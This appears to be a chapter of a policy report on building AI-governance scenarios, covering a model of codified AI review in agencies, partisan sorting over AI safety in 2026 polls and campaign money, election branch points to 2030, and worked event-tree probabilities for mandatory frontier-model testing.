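| 0.5 | 10% | 30% | 37% |
| 1 | 0% | 45% | 45% |

The first half of the reform makes the state safer, but the second half removes nearly all of that gain. Peterson proves that, under the model's assumptions, the effect of codification changes from protective to harmful at most once.

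Peterson also defines a critical scale, above which p exceeds a level of concern the analyst chooses. With full codification and a 50 percent level, the critical scale in the example is about 0.59, so expanding AI review from half of decisions to 60 percent would cross it. If s stays fixed, p rises fastest at the start and then levels off, so the critical scale is less of a tipping point than its name suggests. A sharper rise requires a further assumption, such as s increasing with scale. Peterson thinks codification usually does grow with scale, because human reviewers can't handle many uncertain cases.

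The model produces hysteresis because repair takes resources. Budget pressure or a crisis pushes agencies to adopt more AI review. When the pressure passes, even a well-meaning government may undo only part of the expansion, because each further repair takes more resources than it seems to be worth. The government keeps the audit records and makes the criteria somewhat harder to exploit, but may stop before the system is back below the critical scale.

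These results assume that safeguards stay fixed while agencies adopt AI, that the institutions adopting it act in good faith, and that codification deters open abuse with diminishing returns and leaves a large gray area of law. Peterson acknowledges that the harmful effect can disappear if clearer rules shrink that gray area quickly enough. The model contains no data, so it can't show how large these effects are.

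One testable prediction is that, after a change of government, agencies with widespread, standardized AI review will take actions that critics contest but that pass every procedure more often than other agencies do. The difference should be largest where insiders get quick feedback and the same people run the review and carry out the decisions, and smaller where AI only advises. Another prediction is that expansions made under pressure will later shrink only partly.

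The federal inventories of AI uses, which Vought's memo kept, could help measure how widespread such review was before January 2029. Researchers could then compare the lawsuits agencies won before and after a change of president, allowing for the possibility that agencies with more AI also do more controversial work. The model would be in serious doubt if agencies with extensive AI review showed no greater increase in wins than the others, or if governments regularly dismantled their crisis systems in full.

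The chief AI officers' new role is a real example of a successor giving an inherited post a different purpose. It does not test the model, because nobody had to probe the boundary between what passes and what is flagged to make this change.

### A checklist for leftovers

The "what survived" field in the coding scheme can hold five kinds of things that outlast a rule. A scenario writer should fill in the field when a rule ends and again if a later government restores the rule.

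| Leftover | What to record | The 2023 order, as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Who still does the work, and who has left | Chief AI officers remain; the testing center has an acting head and has lost staff |
| Data access | What officials can still see, and whether companies can refuse | Voluntary access to models; no required reports on training |
| Contracts | Which agreements still apply, and on whose terms | Renegotiated testing agreements; new federal purchasing terms |
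| Standards | Which thresholds, definitions and tests others still use | The 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53; NIST's voluntary guidance |
| Expectations | Whether companies expect the rule to return, and how they prepare | OpenAI wants a stronger center; unclear for the reporting duty |

Each entry also needs rough estimates of how long the leftover would last without support and how long it would take to rebuild. A company can end voluntary access in a day and restore it almost as quickly. An experienced testing team might take a year to break up and several years to replace, so if a scenario restores the rule in 2029, the protection may not return until the 2030s.

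## Whether the parties have sorted on AI safety

How often AI rules change after elections depends partly on whether Democrats and Republicans disagree about AI safety, because presidents tend to revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with. Partisan sorting is the process by which people's positions on an issue come to line up with their party. Voters, officials and donors can each sort without the others. For example, most voters in both American parties have long supported background checks for all gun buyers, but their representatives in Congress mostly vote on them along party lines.

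### Voters

The Associated Press and the research center NORC polled 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans held that view. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 74 percent of Democrats, 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of independents wanted more regulation, so support didn't fall steadily from left to right. Another September poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), asked 1,007 likely voters whether they prioritized safety or innovation, and large majorities of both parties chose safety.

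One way to measure sorting is by how often someone could correctly guess a voter's party from their answer to a poll question. In a group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the accuracy of the best guess is 50 percent plus half the percentage-point gap between the parties' answers.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Correct guesses of party | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
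| Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 | 54% | *Trump and AI* |
| Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 | 57% | Navigator Research |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | 61% | Labow |
| Approve of Trump's AI policy | 4% | 40% | 36 | 68% | *Trump and AI* |
| Approve of Trump as president | 4% | 77% | 73 | 87% | *Trump and AI* |

By this measure, voters have sorted very little by party on AI itself. The partisan gap is wider when a question mentions Trump, but even then 42 percent of Republicans were unsure what they thought of his AI policy, so many of his supporters have not yet adopted his views on AI.

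Poll answers also depend on whether the question mentions a trade-off. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about eight in ten adults overall called this highly important. But Republicans were more likely to stress competition with China, and Democrats the environment. A Politico poll that month asked whether it would be acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that they were split on this trade-off. Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead. The trade-off question is probably a better guide to how voters would respond to an actual bill, because the bill's opponents will talk about China.

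Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll, 42 percent of voters trusted Republicans more on the issue and 40 percent trusted Democrats more, according to Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. When AP-NORC let people answer "neither", 39 percent did, while only 23 percent chose the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. Even among each party's own supporters, only about half thought their party was better equipped to handle AI, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report from the AP-NORC data. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, however, found a significant Democratic advantage in the same month.

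Poll results also differ on how much voters care about AI. The share who put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 21 percent in October 2026, according to Navigator Research, but 61 percent chose inflation. After the November midterms, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that just 1 percent of voters named AI as what drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet CBS News reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters (2026, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*). Both results can be right, since a voter can have several major factors but only one main reason.

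Among AI issues, the two parties' voters agree most visibly on data centers. Opponents of data center development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November, and the law professor Nathaniel Persily told Mills' panel that Democratic and Republican areas voted similarly. But people who vote against a data center may be worried about electricity bills or water rather than dangerous models. Most Republicans in the CBS exit polls opposed a data center in their area and still voted Republican, so their opposition put little pressure on the party.

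### Officials

The most detailed survey of officials predates the reversals. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, halving the gap to 16 points.

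Support for regulation grew much more among Republican officials, but it had less room to grow among Democrats. The net gain equaled 44 percent of the Republicans who had not supported regulation in 2022 and 36 percent of the Democrats who had not. The survey also found that the parties differed more over policies than over AI's likely effects. Its second wave ended months before Biden signed his AI order, so it can't show how Republican officials reacted once regulation had become a Democratic president's policy.

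Congressional votes are harder to interpret than the survey. The Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium on state AI laws, but a senator could oppose it to protect state powers without supporting any safety rule. House members had voted on the moratorium only as part of a tax and spending bill, so their votes reveal little about their views on AI.

The frontier bills of 2026 are clearer evidence of whether the parties have sorted. The FRONTIER Act has a sponsor from each party, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, while the stricter SAFE AI Act had attracted only one Republican by early December. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) says she now plans to tighten the FRONTIER Act by placing independent evaluators inside the largest labs, making developers report near misses, and letting the government order specific corrections or pause a model. These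 changes may not get bipartisan support.

Trahan presents the fight over state laws as Republicans wanting to erase them and Democrats defending them, though her own June draft with Obernolte would also have overridden state laws. The three states whose frontier AI laws she mentions, California, New York and Illinois, all have Democratic governors and legislatures, which is some evidence of sorting. But Newsom vetoed the stricter California bill, and Hochul insisted on weakening New York's.

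Both parties are also divided in Washington. In September, Trump attacked AI "doomers" online, while other Republicans took more nuanced positions and Democrats had no common plan, according to Rothschild. Two weeks later, Trump announced the accord on auditing. Republican Senator Budd had already objected to the order that stopped the federal testing center from publishing. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* contrasts Bores, a New York legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, with Illinois Democrats who seemed happy to take campaign money from the AI industry.

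### Campaign money

Most of that money comes from super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future's rival, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

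Each network has an arm for each party. According to Gizmodo's *The Latest Thing AI Is Accelerating Is How Much U.S. Elections Suck*, Public First's arms are Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Donors would have little reason to fund a Republican arm if they thought AI safety was a Democratic issue.

Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Leading the Future and the rival network Public First fought their most expensive contest in a Democratic primary, over Bores' campaign for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. By a slightly lower count from The Intercept, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI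 Super PAC* (2026), the race accounted for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that Democratic voters rejected regulation.

Elsewhere, AI super PACs often spent their money on likely winners. Transformer found that Leading the Future's Republican arm had spent over $1.2 million on two primary candidates whose races were never close. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

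The groups did badly in the competitive races they entered. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, gives results for individual contests:

| Race | AI group's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future backed the Republican, Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First opposed the Republican, Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
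| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First backed the Republican, Rhett Marques, in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future backed the Republican, Laurie Buckhout, in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules, later opposed her | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, backed the Republican, Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |

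These results are weak evidence about AI, because Democrats did well across the country. Both sides of the AI dispute funded Republicans who lost. One small campaign did try to make AI a party issue. In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future ran an ad supporting a Republican who lost. The ad promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit.

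### Climate, factions or convergence?

Some evidence suggests that AI is becoming a party issue, as climate change did. In the late 1990s, Democratic and Republican voters gave similar answers about whether global warming had begun, and in 2008 both presidential candidates supported a cap on carbon emissions. The parties moved far apart soon afterwards. This split would have been hard to predict from a 1990s poll, so small gaps between the parties on AI in 2026 don't rule out a similar one. The disagreement over China could widen those gaps, especially if a Republican president keeps arguing that safety rules would help China win.

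However, a Republican administration tightened federal AI policy in 2026, and the largest donors still support candidates in both parties. The trend among voters is also unclear. To show that voters are sorting, pollsters would need to ask the same question over several years and find a growing gap between the parties. In the local officials' survey, which covers two years, the gap shrank.

A second interpretation is that the main disagreement is within each party. This best fits the behavior of officials and donors, because it explains why Trump could drop an order in May and sign a similar one in June, and why the most expensive AI contest of 2026 was between Democrats. But the parties could still sort later. One faction may win control of its party, and candidates who disagree may then change their positions or lose primaries.

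Others expect public worry to pull both parties toward stricter rules. Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* (2026) predicted that anti-AI candidates would emerge in both parties and reinforce the backlash. There are early signs of this on data centers. An adviser to Democratic campaigns on Mills' panel said that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both grew more skeptical of data centers before the November election. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, July 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test for developers.

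An international experiment suggests why worry about AI might spread across party lines. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical regulations. People who saw AI as risky were more likely to support regulation, but left-right ideology made no significant difference. Lundgren and Tallberg expect opinion to change as people experience AI's effects. But their analysis of ideology pooled all seven countries, and party loyalty could work differently in the United States.

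Public agreement may also have little effect on Congress, as with background checks. Voters who want AI regulation but choose candidates mainly on inflation give politicians little reason to regulate AI. Convergence is therefore more plausible on data centers, where voters could act directly through local ballots, than on testing frontier models.

### Settings for a scenario

The table gives the settings for the running example under each view. The swing is the expected change in federal testing policy when the presidency changes party. It is measured in steps, where one step is a move such as from voluntary to mandatory testing. The weights are judgments about the years to 2030, because no study estimates them.

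| View | Swing when the presidency changes party | Effect of a shock | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes a party issue | About one step, soon after the inauguration | Moves mainly one party and widens the gap | 30% |
| Each party stays divided | About 0.3 of a step on average, in either direction | Strengthens one faction in both parties, perhaps briefly | 50% |
| The parties converge | About 0.1 of a step | Moves both parties toward stricter rules | 20% |

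Suppose a Democrat takes office in January 2029. If AI has become a partisan issue and federal policy still leaves testing voluntary, the new president pushes to make it mandatory, and the next Republican president tries to end the requirement. If each party is still divided internally, the outcome depends more on appointments and the balance in Congress, and policy can change in the middle of a term. If the parties have converged, testing may have become mandatory before the election.

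These are better run as separate scenarios, because their weighted average, a swing of about 0.47 of a step (0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1), matches none of the three views. The convergence scenario needs some way for rules to loosen, such as a recession or a loss of public interest. Without one, rules in that scenario could only tighten.

The limited evidence on shocks suggests that scenarios should let them move both parties toward stricter regulation. Support for regulation rose among local officials of both parties after ChatGPT appeared, and the announcement of Mythos probably helped push a Republican administration to act. The parties may still choose different remedies. Republicans could favor security controls that protect America's lead over China, while Democrats add legal liability and protection for workers. A scenario can show both parties becoming stricter but disagreeing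 about which policies to keep when power changes hands.

If Obernolte and other Republicans abandon the tightened FRONTIER Act, or Public First closes its Republican arm, a writer should give more weight to the scenario in which AI becomes a party issue.

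## Elections, changes of leader and shocks as branch points

To use those settings, a scenario writer needs to know when policy could swing. A branch point is a dated event, such as an election, after which a scenario can continue in different ways. Some branch points are scheduled years ahead, but the writer has to choose dates for others, such as a resignation or an AI accident.

### The calendar to 2030

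| Date | Event | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| January 3, 2027 | New US Congress | Who controls the agenda in both houses; unfinished bills lapse |
| Autumn 2027 | China's Party Congress | The party's leadership and priorities for five years |
| Early 2028 | US presidential primaries | Each party's candidate, and so its position on AI |
| November 7, 2028 | US presidential and congressional elections | Who will sign or veto bills from 2029 |
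| January 20, 2029 | US inauguration | Executive orders and agency practice, from the first day |
| June 2029 | European Parliament elections | The next Commission, which proposes EU laws |
| By August 2029 | British general election | Whether Britain passes a bill on AI developers |
| November 5, 2030 | US midterm elections | Congress from 2031, so little before the end of 2030 |

Policy usually changes when people take office, which can be months after they win. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on inauguration day in 2025, eleven weeks after the election. Expectations change sooner. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that on the morning after the November 2026 midterms, Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short-term bans on new data centers that could affect about 45 percent of planned American expansion. A scenario about investment should therefore branch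 on election day, while a scenario about legal duties should branch on the day the winners take office.

*The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for placing the branch point at the primaries, before the general election. It expects the general-election candidates of both parties to sound cautious about AI, so the real choice would come in the primaries, which are open in both parties. Few voters choose a candidate because of AI, which weakens the argument. But the primaries could still decide AI policy if voters pick someone for other reasons who has firm views on testing.

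Dates written into rules can also be branch points. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems begin on December 2, 2027 unless lawmakers postpone them again, and the preemption of state laws proposed in June 2026 would expire after three years.

### Events without a date

A leader can leave office between elections, as Keir Starmer did in Britain in July 2026. President Trump turned 80 in June 2026, so a scenario that runs to 2029 should include some chance that the vice president takes over. A change of advisers is harder to see from outside but can matter as much. With different advisers, Trump might have signed the order he dropped in May 2026.

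Court rulings can change what a government is able to do, even when no new rule is made. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that a federal appeals panel upheld the designation in September 2026 and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. Nobody knows when the case will end, but a scenario writer can give it a window of several months and include a branch for each outcome.

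AI incidents are the least predictable branch points, and they are likely to recur. In May, a commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) said that Mythos was only the first model to pose a significant national security threat, and that pressure on the government would keep building. Less than two weeks later, Trump signed the June order.

Congress responded much more slowly to the same events. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That week, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's increasingly urgent warnings as meeting political intransigence in Washington. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) shows that some members of both parties were impatient too. On the day of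 the White House accord, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

A scenario in which an incident leads to regulation should also specify who responds, what power they have and how long they take. In 2026, for example, the executive branch acted within weeks of Mythos, while Congress had still passed nothing seven months later.

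### The 2026 midterms

Democrats took the Senate on November 3, 2026, ending Republican control of Washington, as PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) reported. They also won the House, and their caucus will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 260 of the 435 House seats.

At the start of 2026, forecasters didn't think Democrats could take the Senate even in a good year for the party. Democrats needed four more seats and gained nine. A scenario written that January could reasonably have made a Republican Senate the main case for 2027, but it should also have included a Democratic one, because control of the Senate affects which bills can pass.

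The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has the clearest bipartisan support of the three frontier AI bills before Congress. Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including the Republican Scott Franklin and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan's broader June draft. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would set requirements tiered by developer size, including independent audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk assessments. It would also make these standards uniform nationwide.

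Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. The new Congress can therefore start from the FRONTIER Act, the stricter MONITOR or SAFE AI Acts, or a new text.

The table shows how many Republican votes a bill would need if every member voted and every Democrat supported it. Under a long-standing Senate rule, legislation needs 60 votes to move to a final vote, as PolitiFact explains.

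| Step | Votes needed | Democratic caucus | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260–262 | None |
| Reach a final vote in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260–262 | 28–30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Commentators disagree about what follows. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act and requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. He reasons that Democrats need only four Republican senators, that the defeat will embolden Republicans to oppose Trump, and that legislators now fear the AI industry's campaign money less. He also thinks Trump might sign the bill, because the president may blame the advisers who led him to a heavy loss, and because AI companies that expect a Democratic president after 2028 will soften their opposition.

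Londono starts from the same result but concludes nearly the opposite, that only a light-touch bill can survive Trump's veto. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, also stresses that the president keeps his veto, and reports that analysts expect AI capital spending to stay strong in 2027.

The disagreement is mostly about what Trump would do with a bill, and the record doesn't clearly support either side. The June order ruled out mandatory licensing and the September accord relied on company promises, which favors Londono's view. But Trump refused to sign an order in May and signed a similar one in June, so his past positions are a weak guide to what he would do. Hashim's timing looks optimistic, because a month after the election the SAFE AI Act still had only one Republican backer.

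Democrats may not agree among themselves either. Franzen sees "no single Democratic AI mandate" in the results, and points out that the election does not automatically reverse executive policy. It does let Democrats investigate, bargain over spending and block nominees. Besides a strong law and a light one, a scenario writer can therefore include a third possibility, in which Congress passes nothing on frontier models but uses these powers to make the administration's unpublished testing program much more visible. Congress could also attach testing rules to a spending or defense bill that the president doesn't want to veto.

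If Trump signed the SAFE AI Act in April 2027, most of its measures would take effect only after an 18-month delay, in October 2028, a few weeks before the presidential election. The law might not require any testing until then. The next president would inherit a law with almost no record of enforcement, and rules seem easiest to weaken when they are that new.

### AI 2027 and Plan A

Narrative timelines, which tell a story month by month, should be better than two-by-two grids at including elections, because they already have dates. The best known, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), makes less use of elections than it could. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own research, with a Chinese rival close behind. The entry for late 2026 covers a stock market boom, turmoil in the job market for junior programmers, new Defense Department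 contracts and a protest of 10,000 people in Washington, but doesn't mention the midterm elections.

Kokotajlo and colleagues could not have known in April 2025 who would win the election. But they describe their forecast through the end of 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, and the election was a major political event with a certain date in that period. They also say their goal is predictive accuracy, so they can't defend leaving the election out as they could if their scenario were meant to test policies.

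A better defense is that Congress wouldn't have had time to affect events much. In *AI 2027*, AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task within a single year, and a new Congress could easily spend that year on hearings. Even so, hearings and subpoenas could expose a secret project, which would change the options available to the company and the president.

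The scenario does include a reversal in China. The country's leader has long distrusted software companies and preferred manufacturing, but in mid-2026 he commits fully to AI and begins to nationalize Chinese AI research. He does this in response to warnings that China is falling behind, without any election or change of leader. Singer and Sheehan give a similar explanation for why Chinese leaders eased the real crackdown in 2022.

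*AI 2027* has two endings, "race" and "slowdown". Kokotajlo and colleagues finished the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. This is a good way to compare two decisions, but it doesn't give a probability for either ending or connect the endings to the political calendar.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends delaying superintelligence to 2040 rather than forecasting that this will happen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the delay depends on a verified agreement between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. In the plan, several shocks like Mythos convince the American government in the late 2020s that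 events are out of control. A "hypothetical wise statesman president" then proposes the deal and China accepts, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the plan's contributors.

A plan can reasonably assume a wise president, since its purpose is to tell leaders what to do. Anyone who turns the plan into a forecast has to treat a wise president as one branch and give that branch a probability. Later elections need branches too. A deal signed in 2029 would have to survive the inaugurations of 2033 and 2037 to last until 2040. If each new president had a 20 percent chance of abandoning it (an invented figure), the deal would have a 64 percent chance of surviving both, before counting anything that might happen in China.

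### Political dates are fixed and AI dates move

In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than its AI ones. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

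If they are right, President Trump, the Congress elected in November 2026 and the current agency heads will be in charge when this happens. The 2028 election would come after the event, so much of the discussion of what the next president should do about AI would concern how to manage the event's results.

The forecasts themselves have moved a good deal in one year:

- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Continuing at that pace would put the takeoff to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029.
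- In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated coder, an earlier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their timelines had barely changed.
- In November they shortened them sharply, mainly because the evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speedup by November.

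The date of the presidential election, November 7, 2028, is fixed, so it makes sense to draw the political calendar first and then try the AI milestone at different points on it. A writer can run the scenario with the milestone in 2027, during the 2028 campaign, and after January 2029, noting who holds office each time. The simple models in the November update give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, so the first two cases deserve the most attention.

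The two sets of dates also affect each other. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but a strict federal law could cause one. A scenario contradicts itself if it includes both a 2027 milestone and a 2027 law that stops companies from training their strongest models, unless the law comes too late to affect the milestone or exempts models that companies use only internally.

### A tree for the running example

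An event tree lists the possible results at each branch point. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path. The tree below shows how to calculate the probability that the United States will be in the mandatory state at the end of 2030. All its numbers are illustrative.

A binding law has a 0.4 chance of being signed before 2029, an estimate between Hashim's optimism and Londono's doubt. If signed, it has a 0.95 chance of lasting to the end of 2030. If no law is signed, the winner of the 2028 presidential election has a 0.5 chance of favoring mandatory testing, and a president who favors it has a 0.7 chance of putting it in place.

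| Path | Calculation | Probability | Mandatory testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law signed and lasts | 0.4 × 0.95 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Law signed but undone | 0.4 × 0.05 | 0.02 | No |
| No law; favorable president acts | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.21 | Yes |
| No law; favorable president fails | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.09 | No |
| No law; unfavorable president | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 | No |

The two "yes" paths add up to 0.59. The probability of "yes" is 0.38 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.80 if the favorable candidate wins in 2028, and 0.38 otherwise. The election result therefore changes the probability by 42 percentage points, all from the cases where Congress hasn't already passed a law. If the chance of an earlier law were 0.7 instead of 0.4, the difference would be only 21 points.

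A 0.95 chance that the law lasts three and a half years implies a yearly risk of about 1.5 percent, well below the 4 to 5 percent yearly rate at which Congress substantially changes or ends federal programs. At 4.5 percent a year, the law would have a 0.85 chance of lasting and the total would fall to 0.55. The 0.7 is probably too high, because a president apparently can't impose mandatory testing by executive order and would need Congress to pass a law within two years.

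The writer can also use the tree to respond to news. Suppose half of the 0.4 chance of a law falls in 2027. If that year ends without a law, the chance of one in 2028 is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and the total drops to 0.50.

The date the question asks about matters even more. If the superhuman researcher arrives at the end of 2027, a planner will want to know whether testing is mandatory then. With a 0.2 chance of a law in 2027 and a 0.25 chance that such a law applies within months, the probability that testing is mandatory is 0.05. For a milestone that soon, what officials do in practice matters much more than the text of the law, since the export controls of June 2026 took effect without any new law.

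### Common errors

The party that wins the 2028 election may not determine how strict AI rules are, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to label the branches "Democrat" and "Republican" and give one strict rules and the other loose rules. In August 2026, Axios (2026) asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates whether they supported Bernie Sanders' call for AI companies to stop building machines that people cannot control. Only one answered directly. Axios also reported that in January, eleven advocacy groups had complained that the leaders of a new House Democratic commission on AI had deep ties to big technology companies.

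The tree therefore branches on the winner's position rather than the winner's party. In a hypothetical election, each party has an even chance of winning, and the probability that the winner favors mandatory testing is 0.65 for a Democrat and 0.35 for a Republican. The chance that testing becomes mandatory is then 0.65 after a Democratic win and 0.53 after a Republican one. Knowing the winner's party changes the estimate by about 13 points, while knowing the winner's position changes it by 42.

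Writers also leave out shocks because they can't date them. The tree has no branch for an AI incident, so its 0.4 chance of a law has to allow for one. Suppose the chance of a serious incident before 2029 is one in three, or about 18 percent a year, and the chance of a law is 0.6 with an incident and 0.3 without one. The weighted average is still 0.4, so the total remains 0.59, but it is 0.71 with an incident and 0.53 without one. A writer who added an incident branch and kept 0.4 as the chance of a law without an incident would count the effect twice. Some shocks could reduce the chance of a law, such as a Chinese breakthrough that made Congress afraid to slow American companies.

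The opposite mistake is to add branches that change nothing. If all eight events in the calendar had two results, they would produce 2⁸ = 256 paths, most of them nearly the same. A branch should stay only if the estimated final probability differs meaningfully between its two sides. By this test, a scenario about American testing policy doesn't need a branch for the European elections, though a scenario about the AI Act would. It probably doesn't need one for China's Party Congress either, but a scenario about a deal like Plan A's would, because the leaders chosen there would decide whether to accept the deal.

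## Putting reversals into end-state scenarios

Many scenario sets consist of a few possible worlds at a single final date, often arranged as the corners of a two-by-two grid. An event tree needs a series of dates, so these end-state scenarios need a different way to represent reversals.

A grid of end states doesn't show how a world got to its position or how long it will stay there. For example, a grid for 2032 might sort worlds by how fast AI has progressed and whether the US government requires testing of frontier models. In one world, Congress makes testing mandatory in 2027 and leaves the law unchanged. In another, Congress passes the same law, repeals it in 2029 and restores it in early 2032 after an accident. If AI progressed equally fast in both, they fall in the same corner of the grid. But the second government has less experience of testing, and its law is less likely to last because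 it is new again and its opponents have already repealed it once.

The scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) have the same problem. Their two main axes are the speed of AI progress and how far a single developer dominates, and neither measures governance. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes the five scenarios. Progress stalls in "Plateau", a few American companies dominate in "Big AI", an accident leads to international agreements in "Diplomacy", the United States and China compete in "Arms Race", and AI systems rapidly improve themselves in "Takeoff". Each scenario has two endings, which helps. In "Diplomacy", for example, cooperation grows into a global treaty in one ending and weakens in the other.

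### Repairs that keep the grid

An author can give every end state two histories, one steady and one with a reversal. Climate research has a similar pair. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes seven emissions scenarios for the next round of climate modeling. Two of them, "Very Low" and "Low-to-Negative", aim to bring global warming back to 1.5 °C. In the first, countries cut emissions as fast as is plausible. In the second, they overshoot the target by more and then remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. Comparing the two helps researchers test whether the climate returns to the same condition or shows hysteresis, meaning that its final condition depends on the path taken. Someone writing AI scenarios could use a pair of histories to explore whether a reversal has a lasting effect on testers'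 skills or developers' trust. This doubles the number of stories, and the extra ones are wasted unless the author works out what is different at the end.

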